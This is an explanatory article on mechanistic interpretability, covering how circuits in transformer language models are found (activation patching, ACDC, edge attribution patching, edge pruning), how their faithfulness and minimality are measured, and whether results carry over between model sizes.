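# Minimal circuits in language models and whether they carry over between model sizes

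## Circuits in language models and how they are found

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's internal parts that is enough to produce one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by breaking down its internal computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces research on circuits to work from 2020 and describes its later spread to language models. Almost all language models are transformers, so this section first explains how a transformer is built.

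### The transformer as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each one. At first the vector encodes only the token and its position. In each layer, the model's components compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. This view of the transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

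The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from that token and earlier ones, then copies in a transformed "value" from wherever the match is good. An MLP block is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Most circuit research has used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

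Because components only ever add to the stream, the input to component $i$ is a plain sum of everything that came earlier:

$$x_i = y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j$$

where $y_0$ is the initial vector and $y_j$ is the output of component $j$. Each term of the sum can count as a separate wire from $j$ to $i$, even when many layers lie between them. This turns the model into a graph whose nodes are components and whose wires are edges, and a circuit is a subset of that graph. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put the number of edges in GPT-2 small at 32,491. All but about 1,200 of them lead into attention heads, since each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value) and each input has an edge from every component in the layers below. The number of edges therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

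### One task and one patch

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The mean across 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

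To find out which components produce this preference, researchers need a second prompt that removes or reverses it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) changed only the giver, so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". The original is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues instead replaced the second "John" with a third name, which leaves the model roughly undecided, and Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names. The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components are found, because the comparison can only reveal those whose output differs between the two prompts. It misses a head that does the same thing in both, such as one that detects that the sentence needs a name.

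Activation patching then takes three runs of the model. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

1. Run the clean prompt and store every component's output. "Mary" gets a logit of 16.0 and "John" 12.5, a difference of 3.5.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store every output again. The logits swap, and the difference is −3.5.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, but when the computation reaches one chosen head, overwrite that head's output with its value from the corrupted run. Everything downstream recomputes. "Mary" now gets 15.2 and "John" 12.9, a difference of 2.3.

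The patch causes a drop of 1.2 logits, which is the measured effect of that head on this pair of prompts. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this direction noising and treat it as a test of whether the component is necessary. Denoising is the reverse, inserting a clean value into the corrupted run to measure how much of the right answer it restores. The two can give different results if another head can do the same job, because noising either head alone may then have almost no effect while denoising either one restores much of the right answer.

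Ablation is the broader term for replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They instead used averages over their three-name sentences.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads with a direct effect on the logits, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on down to the early layers. To do this, they developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only as it arrives at chosen later components and holds the other heads at their clean values. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

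| Role | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pick up the signal and steer the name-movers away from "John" |
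| Name-mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Take over when the name-movers are missing |

Put as a procedure, the mechanism is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one left over. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.)

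Wang and colleagues tested some of these roles directly. To check that name-movers copy names in general, they computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid or which position to avoid. They patched in those heads' outputs from sentences where the two names had swapped places in the opening clause, so that the position was wrong but the name was still right. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77, so position has the larger effect. A 2024 follow-up on how layers communicate, *Talking Heads*, located this kind of inhibition signal in a small subspace of the residual stream, which earlier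 layers write to and later layers read from.

Ablating all three name-movers unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little before now did the copying. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this. The count of eight backup heads is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on a 2% cut-off for effect size, and only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name-movers.

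When Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit, the 26 heads in it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. All the MLP blocks were still running, and ablating every MLP block after the first dropped the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit is therefore a set of attention heads that works when the MLP blocks are intact, and nobody in 2022 had explained what those blocks contribute.

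Induction heads also appear in many tasks other than IOI. In the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", they make "ley" a likely next token. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer records that the preceding token was "Durs". At the second "Durs", the induction head uses this record to attend to the first "ley" and raises the logit of "ley". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases cannot help. The heads attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and they increase that token's logit.

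Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. They had causal evidence for small models and mainly correlational evidence for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test at intermediate sizes, using synthetic token sequences. Zeroing the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above it. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. In IOI, induction heads serve a different purpose. Their output gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

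### Automated discovery

This work took a lot of manual patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described the usual workflow as three steps: choosing a behaviour with prompts and a metric, choosing the granularity of the graph, and patching repeatedly until only the important parts remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

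ACDC starts with the whole graph and works back from the output towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, feeds the corrupted value through the edge, and uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the corrupted value raises the divergence by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. For example, if the divergence is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.05, ACDC removes an edge whose removal raises the divergence to 0.12 but keeps one whose removal would raise it to 0.30.

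On the "greater-than" task (completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year), ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. It was less dependable elsewhere, where its results changed with the threshold, the metric, the type of corruption and, in one case, the order in which it visited the edges. On IOI, it missed the negative name-movers unless the threshold was very small.

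Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges individually. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effect of corrupting an edge from the slope of the metric at the clean run:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

If an edge carried a single number that went from 2 to 5, and the slope there was −0.4, the predicted change would be 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the slopes for all edges at once. Scoring the whole graph therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

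The weakness is that a slope at one point can be a poor guide to what happens far away from it. When Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with true patching effects in a small model, the correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$). In the worst case the curve is flat at the clean run and steep further on, and EAP then gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

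$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, $z$ and $z'$ are the two prompts as vectors, and $\nabla_v$ is the slope with respect to $v$'s input. Five steps ($m = 5$) were enough in practice, at about five times the cost of EAP.

EAP-IG improved on EAP by a large margin on some tasks. For subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge selections contained no connected path, partly because EAP scored an essential edge from the input to the first MLP block too low. EAP-IG did not score that edge too low. But on IOI, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits from real patching passed 80%. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a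 version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods.

Edge pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treats the search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge gets an adjustable mask $\mu$ between 0 and 1, so that the edge delivers

$$\mu\, y_{\text{clean}} + (1-\mu)\, y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

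Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most masks towards 0. A cut-off then rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with masks of 1 form the circuit. Unlike the methods that consider edges one at a time, this accounts for how edges depend on one another.

### What discovery costs as models grow

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using one Nvidia H100 processor. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges.

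| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts | KL divergence from the full model (200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | no result | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s | 3.47 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s | 0.25 |

Choosing between the two names at random would score about 0.69, so at this size only the edge-pruning circuit did much better than chance. The comparison did not include EAP-IG. EAP's poor result does not necessarily contradict the title of Syed and colleagues' paper, because they judged methods by how well they recovered edges from hand-found circuits. A circuit can include most of those edges and still reproduce the model's outputs badly.

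ACDC took more than five hours to search GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. The algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges. Syed and colleagues overstated this growth when they wrote that the compute ACDC needs rises exponentially with the number of nodes, but ACDC is still too slow for much larger models. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter programming model, has 3.87 million edges, about 120 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each run takes roughly 100 times as much compute. By this rough estimate, the search would take seven or eight years on the same processor.

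Edge pruning worked on CodeLlama-13B but required 32 H100s, partly because of the memory needed to store every component's output separately, where an ordinary model keeps only the sum. For evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True", it found a circuit of 1,041 edges with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region of the circuit and left the rest for future work. The circuit is very sparse for a model of that size, but none of these algorithms helps researchers work out what its edges do.

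The work involved is the practical reason researchers want results from small models to carry over to large ones. Testing whether they do requires model families, which are sets of models that share a design and differ mainly in size. GPT-2 is the oldest family in regular use, while Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are newer families of downloadable models. Pythia, built for studying training, ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and includes 154 saved stages of training for each model. EAP-IG needs the same number of passes whatever the model's size, but each pass takes more computation in a larger model. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG across Pythia's training stages but left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models out of their circuit search because of the computation required.

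## Measuring whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour

A discovery algorithm returns a set of edges whether or not those edges reproduce the model's behaviour, so researchers have to test the result separately. In the standard test, they ablate everything outside the circuit, run the model on the task and compare its performance with the full model's. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two match.

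### The faithfulness score

The usual formula places the circuit on a scale between a fully ablated model and an intact one:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the "empty circuit", the model with everything ablated. The function $m$ measures performance, typically as the average logit difference. A circuit scores 0 if it performs the same as the empty circuit and 1 if it performs the same as the full model.

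Suppose the model's average logit difference on some IOI prompts is 3.5. The corrupted prompts swap the names, so ablating everything gives −3.5. A circuit with a difference of 2.8 then scores (2.8 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.90. A circuit with a difference of 4.2 scores 7.7 / 7 = 1.10, which is just as far from the full model's score of 1. This second circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit, such as the negative name-movers in IOI.

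Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit is the ratio $m(C)/m(M)$, with no baseline subtracted. On that measure, the circuit with a logit difference of 2.8 would score 80% instead of 90%. The two measures agree only when the empty circuit's logit difference is zero.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit parts that the model uses, such as backups. To check for this, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply the same formula to the circuit's complement $\overline{C}$. They ablate the circuit, keep everything else and compute

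$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Despite the name, the best value is 0, which means the rest of the model cannot do the task alone. An IOI circuit that included the three name-movers but not their backups would probably do badly on this test, because the backup heads would still be running. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the same property necessity and measure it as the accuracy that remains after the ablation. They also compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. This comparison is easy to pass, because a small random set of edges will rarely contain a connected path from the input to the output.

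### Scoring circuits of every size

A single faithfulness score depends on how many edges the researcher chose to keep. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, avoids this by scoring a series of circuits of different sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's rules and the results of a competition based on it. MIB covers four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. MIB includes only the combinations of model and task in which the model's accuracy is at least 75%.

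For each combination, MIB takes nine circuits that contain between 0.1% and 50% of the model. It counts a component as equivalent to all its outgoing edges, which puts circuits of components and circuits of edges on one scale. Plotting $f$ against the proportion kept, $k$, gives a curve, and MIB summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

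The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR is useful for finding the components that help with a task, while CMD is useful for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

Neither number is easy to interpret by itself. A random ranking of components gets a CPR of 0.25, not 0, on all six tasks in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). That is the area under the curve if every circuit up to half the model scores 0 and the score then rises in a straight line to 1 for the whole model. Circuits with less than 1% of the model's edges are the ones a person might be able to understand, but the formula gives them little weight because they cover only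 a hundredth of the horizontal axis.

The table gives four methods' results from Arad and colleagues for two of the combinations.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small: CPR | IOI, GPT-2 small: CMD | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1: CPR | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | no result | no result |
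| Stable-edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from three versions of EAP and from edge pruning. Its developers ran it on only three combinations of task and model, and it had the best CPR, or tied for it, on all three. Stable-edge selection (listed as "ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping") addresses the fact that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. It recalculates the scores on many resamples, discards edges whose scores keep changing sign, and then chooses a mix of helpful edges and edges with large effects of either sign. It did well on CMD across most of the benchmark, but badly on multiple choice in Llama 3.1. Plain EAP-IG still had the highest CPR on IOI in Gemma 2, at 3.20.

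In 2026, Arora and colleagues found that relevance patching (RelP) was the best attribution method on MIB. RelP resembles EAP, but it treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed when it computes the slopes. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes another method that scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks.

A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, score well above the full model. A curve with that area lies at least 1.43 away from 1 on average, so the same circuits cannot also have a CMD of 0.03. The two numbers must come from different selections of edges. Keeping the edges that favour the right answer raises CPR, while keeping edges with large effects in either direction brings the circuit's behaviour closer to the model's. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that methods get a worse CMD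 for correctly finding components with negative effects, since including them lowers $f$. This matters most for small circuits, which may contain a negative component without the positive ones that outweigh it in the full model.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The formula does not specify how to ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that a researcher has to make, including the replacement value, whether to replace whole components or single edges, and which token positions to ablate. The seven earlier studies it reviews each used a different combination.

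They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, used average values and spared each circuit head only at the token positions where it has a role. Each change to this recipe moved the score:

- Ablating edges in place of whole heads raised it substantially, to a median well above 100%.
- Resample ablation, which uses a value from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average, lowered it. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
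- Ignoring token positions lowered it.
- Computing the average over more prompts raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The edge-level test with token positions most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, so its median far above 100% weakens the claim that the circuit reproduces the model. Ablating whole heads is a looser test, because a head in the circuit can still send its normal output along edges outside the circuit.

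Miller and colleagues argue that the value used to replace a component's output partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the whole output, while mean and resample ablation remove only the part that varies between prompts. Zero ablation therefore suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that detect that the sentence needs a name, and mean ablation suits one who wants only the components that choose between the names.

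Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries token positions and nothing else that the program uses. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves them intact and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes them, which makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit while testing algorithms that rely on resample ablation, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the true circuit to the ablation and made all the algorithms work on edges, three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

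Changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research. Arad and colleagues' results show a related reversal between models. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP has a CPR of 0.29 when it uses average values to find the circuit and 1.20 when it uses corrupted prompts. In Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the CPR is 0.71 with averages and 0.26 with corrupted prompts, so tuning the method on GPT-2 small would select the worse setting for Qwen2.5.

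### Averages and single prompts

The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4.5 and 2. Averaging first gives 3.25 / 3.5, or 93%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they divided first.

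In the same example, the average is good even though two matches are poor. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases directly. They paired 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on all million pairs. Their three circuits came from earlier work: IOI, greater-than, and a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

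| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit performed best, giving the same most likely answer as the model even on its ten worst pairs. Those pairs were the worst because they combine a late year such as 94, which few numbers exceed, with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any number. The IOI circuit's worst failures often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in such sentences, but they did not identify any. In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the corrupted prompt was the same function, and its parameter "file" appeared in the circuit's answer.

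This test is harsher than the original, in which the clean and corrupted IOI prompts differed only in their names. Here they could also differ in the place and the object, which partly explains the large averages. But finding bad cases doesn't take many samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence.

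### Why 80% can mean different things in different models

A researcher might compare models of different sizes by setting a pass mark, such as 80% faithfulness, and finding the smallest circuit that reaches it in each model. This method has several problems.

A circuit's score is relative to the performance of the model it comes from. Suppose a small model has a logit difference of 3.5 and a large one has a difference of 10, and that an empty circuit has a difference of zero in both. A circuit that scores 80% in the small model has a difference of 2.8, which makes the right name about 16 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 33 times for the full model. A circuit with the same score in the large model has a difference of 8, which makes the right name about 3,000 times as probable, compared with 22,000 times for the full model. The large model's circuit has lost almost no accuracy,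 but its logit difference has fallen by 2.0, nearly three times the small circuit's drop of 0.7.

Circuit size is similarly ambiguous when it is given as a percentage of the model. The three Llama 3 models that Shao and colleagues used have 528, 700 and 1,056 components, so 1% is about 5, 7 or 11 components. The difference is much larger for edges, where 1% is about 325 in GPT-2 small and 38,700 in CodeLlama-13B. Two circuits can therefore make up the same percentage of their models even though only one is small enough for a person to read.

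A circuit may also be unable to reach the pass mark for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to prune GPT-2 small's graph, starting from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest for each task. With all 3,000 edges kept, the faithfulness score, which uses KL divergence instead of the logit difference, was 1.00 on choosing a gendered pronoun but as low as 0.85 on some docstring prompts. A shared target would have been trivial for some tasks and impossible for others, so Khadka set each task's target slightly below its own ceiling.

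That evidence comes from different tasks in one model, but the same problem could arise with one task in different models. If gradient estimates are less accurate in a larger model, its circuit will need more edges to reach 80%, so the model will look less sparse than it is. Comparing whole curves, together with each model's ceiling and raw logit differences, avoids some of these problems.

### Consistency and specificity

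A circuit can pass all these tests and still reveal little about its task. It might be an average over prompts that the model handles differently, or consist of parts that the model uses for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for both problems in five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard halves of a set of school science questions.

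They first found a separate circuit $C_i$ for each of 1,000 examples of a task, made up of the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They then ablated each task circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses than when a random set of components of the same size and mix of types is ablated, as a fraction of its normal accuracy. For specificity, they compared the accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit with the average lost from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowered addition accuracy by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowered it by 40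 on average, the specificity gap would be 20 points.

Li and Subramani did all this with two discovery methods and at two levels of granularity, using either components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or individual neurons inside the MLP blocks as the units.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
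| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across examples, but with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage than ablating another task's. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit did much more damage than ablating another task's, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. The RelP component circuits also have low necessity, since ablating them did not do much more damage than ablating random components. The average gap was 5.4 points, and it came almost entirely from the two Gemma models.

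Although the choice of ablation matters a lot elsewhere, the pattern remained when Li and Subramani repeated the tests with average values instead of zeros. The gaps for EAP-IG became 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and a 10% circuit contains about 24 components. EAP-IG selects MLP blocks for nearly all of those 24 on every task, so the six circuits are almost certain to be similar, and ablating nearly every MLP block would probably ruin performance on any task. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain many more attention heads, but their specificity gaps are also close to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits have 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads in common. The first of those heads looks mostly at the start-of-text marker, while the other two pick out the tokens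 that matter for each task.

Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of addition accuracy and 25% of accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the remaining tasks, ablating the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The circuits depended more on the discovery method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A comparison between a small and a large model therefore needs to use the same method for both. Even then, a high overlap may show only that both models rely on their MLP blocks.

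### Small circuits made of neurons

Neurons are the more specific unit, but a model has hundreds of thousands of them, and many researchers had assumed that any circuit built from them would be too large to use. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Using RelP, they found that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative to neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express a model's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

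Part of the improvement came from Arora and colleagues' choice of units. They used the values inside each MLP block, just after its nonlinear step, whereas earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the block's output. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The circuits were less compact when measured by edges, the connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about a tenth of up to 500,000 candidate edges to pass 80% faithfulness.

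This is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that neurons rarely recur. Arora and colleagues averaged scores over 300 prompt pairs for each of four sentence templates and asked how few neurons could reproduce the behaviour. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example, which is about 24,000 in Gemma 2 2B, and most of those may contribute very little. Reuse stayed low even when they kept only the top 1%, but that is still about 2,400 neurons.

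Reuse is low on IOI for a different reason. Ablating the shared IOI neurons left the models' accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani looked into this in Gemma 2 2B using autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons in their tests. Ablating the 256 features that most examples shared also had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. They concluded that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. At this granularity, a single fixed circuit for IOI would miss the features that select the name.

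Li and Subramani did not test models above 4 billion parameters. They suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity to give each task a circuit that is both stable across examples and distinct from other tasks' circuits, but the trade-off between the two could equally persist.

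## What it means for a circuit to be minimal

A circuit can be faithful and still contain parts that do nothing. The whole model is trivially a faithful circuit, and adding a few idle heads to a good circuit rarely lowers its faithfulness score. Researchers therefore also want circuits to be minimal, meaning free of unnecessary parts. Minimality is hard to define because whether a part is necessary can depend on which other parts are present.

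### Parts that matter only when others are missing

The simplest test of minimality is to remove each part by itself and check whether performance changes. The backup name-movers in the IOI circuit would fail this test because they do little while the name-movers are working.

Wang and colleagues wrote a criterion that keeps the backups. If $F(C)$ is the average logit difference of circuit $C$, then $C$ is minimal when every component $v$ in it has some set $K$ of other components for which

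$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

is large. The researcher removes $K$, then removes $v$ as well, and measures what the extra removal changes. If nothing else can do the work of $v$, then $K$ can be empty. For a backup head, $K$ has to include the name-movers.

With its three name-movers removed, the IOI circuit had a logit difference of 2.11. Removing six of the backup heads one after another lowered this to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. All 26 heads in the circuit passed the minimality test, with scores between about 1% and 37% of the full model's logit difference. One name-mover passed even though removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, because the formula counts a change in either direction.

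A head can pass fairly easily because it has $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) possible sets $K$, and only one has to succeed. An irrelevant head might also reach 1% if someone searched for the set most favourable to it, so the low scores are weak evidence that those heads belong in the circuit.

The criterion also doesn't favour small circuits. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler 13-head one, which had no backup or negative name-movers and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. The 13-head circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. Anyone looking for the smallest faithful circuit would choose the 13-head one. But the full model can still do the task when its name-movers are removed, and the 13-head circuit can't.

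They preferred the larger circuit because they also wanted completeness, which they defined more strictly than the formula in the previous section does. For every set $K$ of circuit components, the circuit without $K$ should perform about as well as the model without $K$. The 26-head circuit did well on this test when $K$ was random or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst $K$ found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so even this circuit leaves out parts that the model can use.

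### Four grades of minimality

Later definitions mostly ignore backups and ask whether a faithful circuit could be made smaller. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four answers. They start from any yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the KL divergence from the full model is below a threshold. A circuit that passes the test is then:

- **quasi-minimal** if it contains at least one part whose removal makes it fail
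- **locally minimal** if removing any single part makes it fail
- **subset-minimal** if removing any set of parts, of whatever size, makes it fail
- **cardinally minimal** if no circuit with fewer parts passes.

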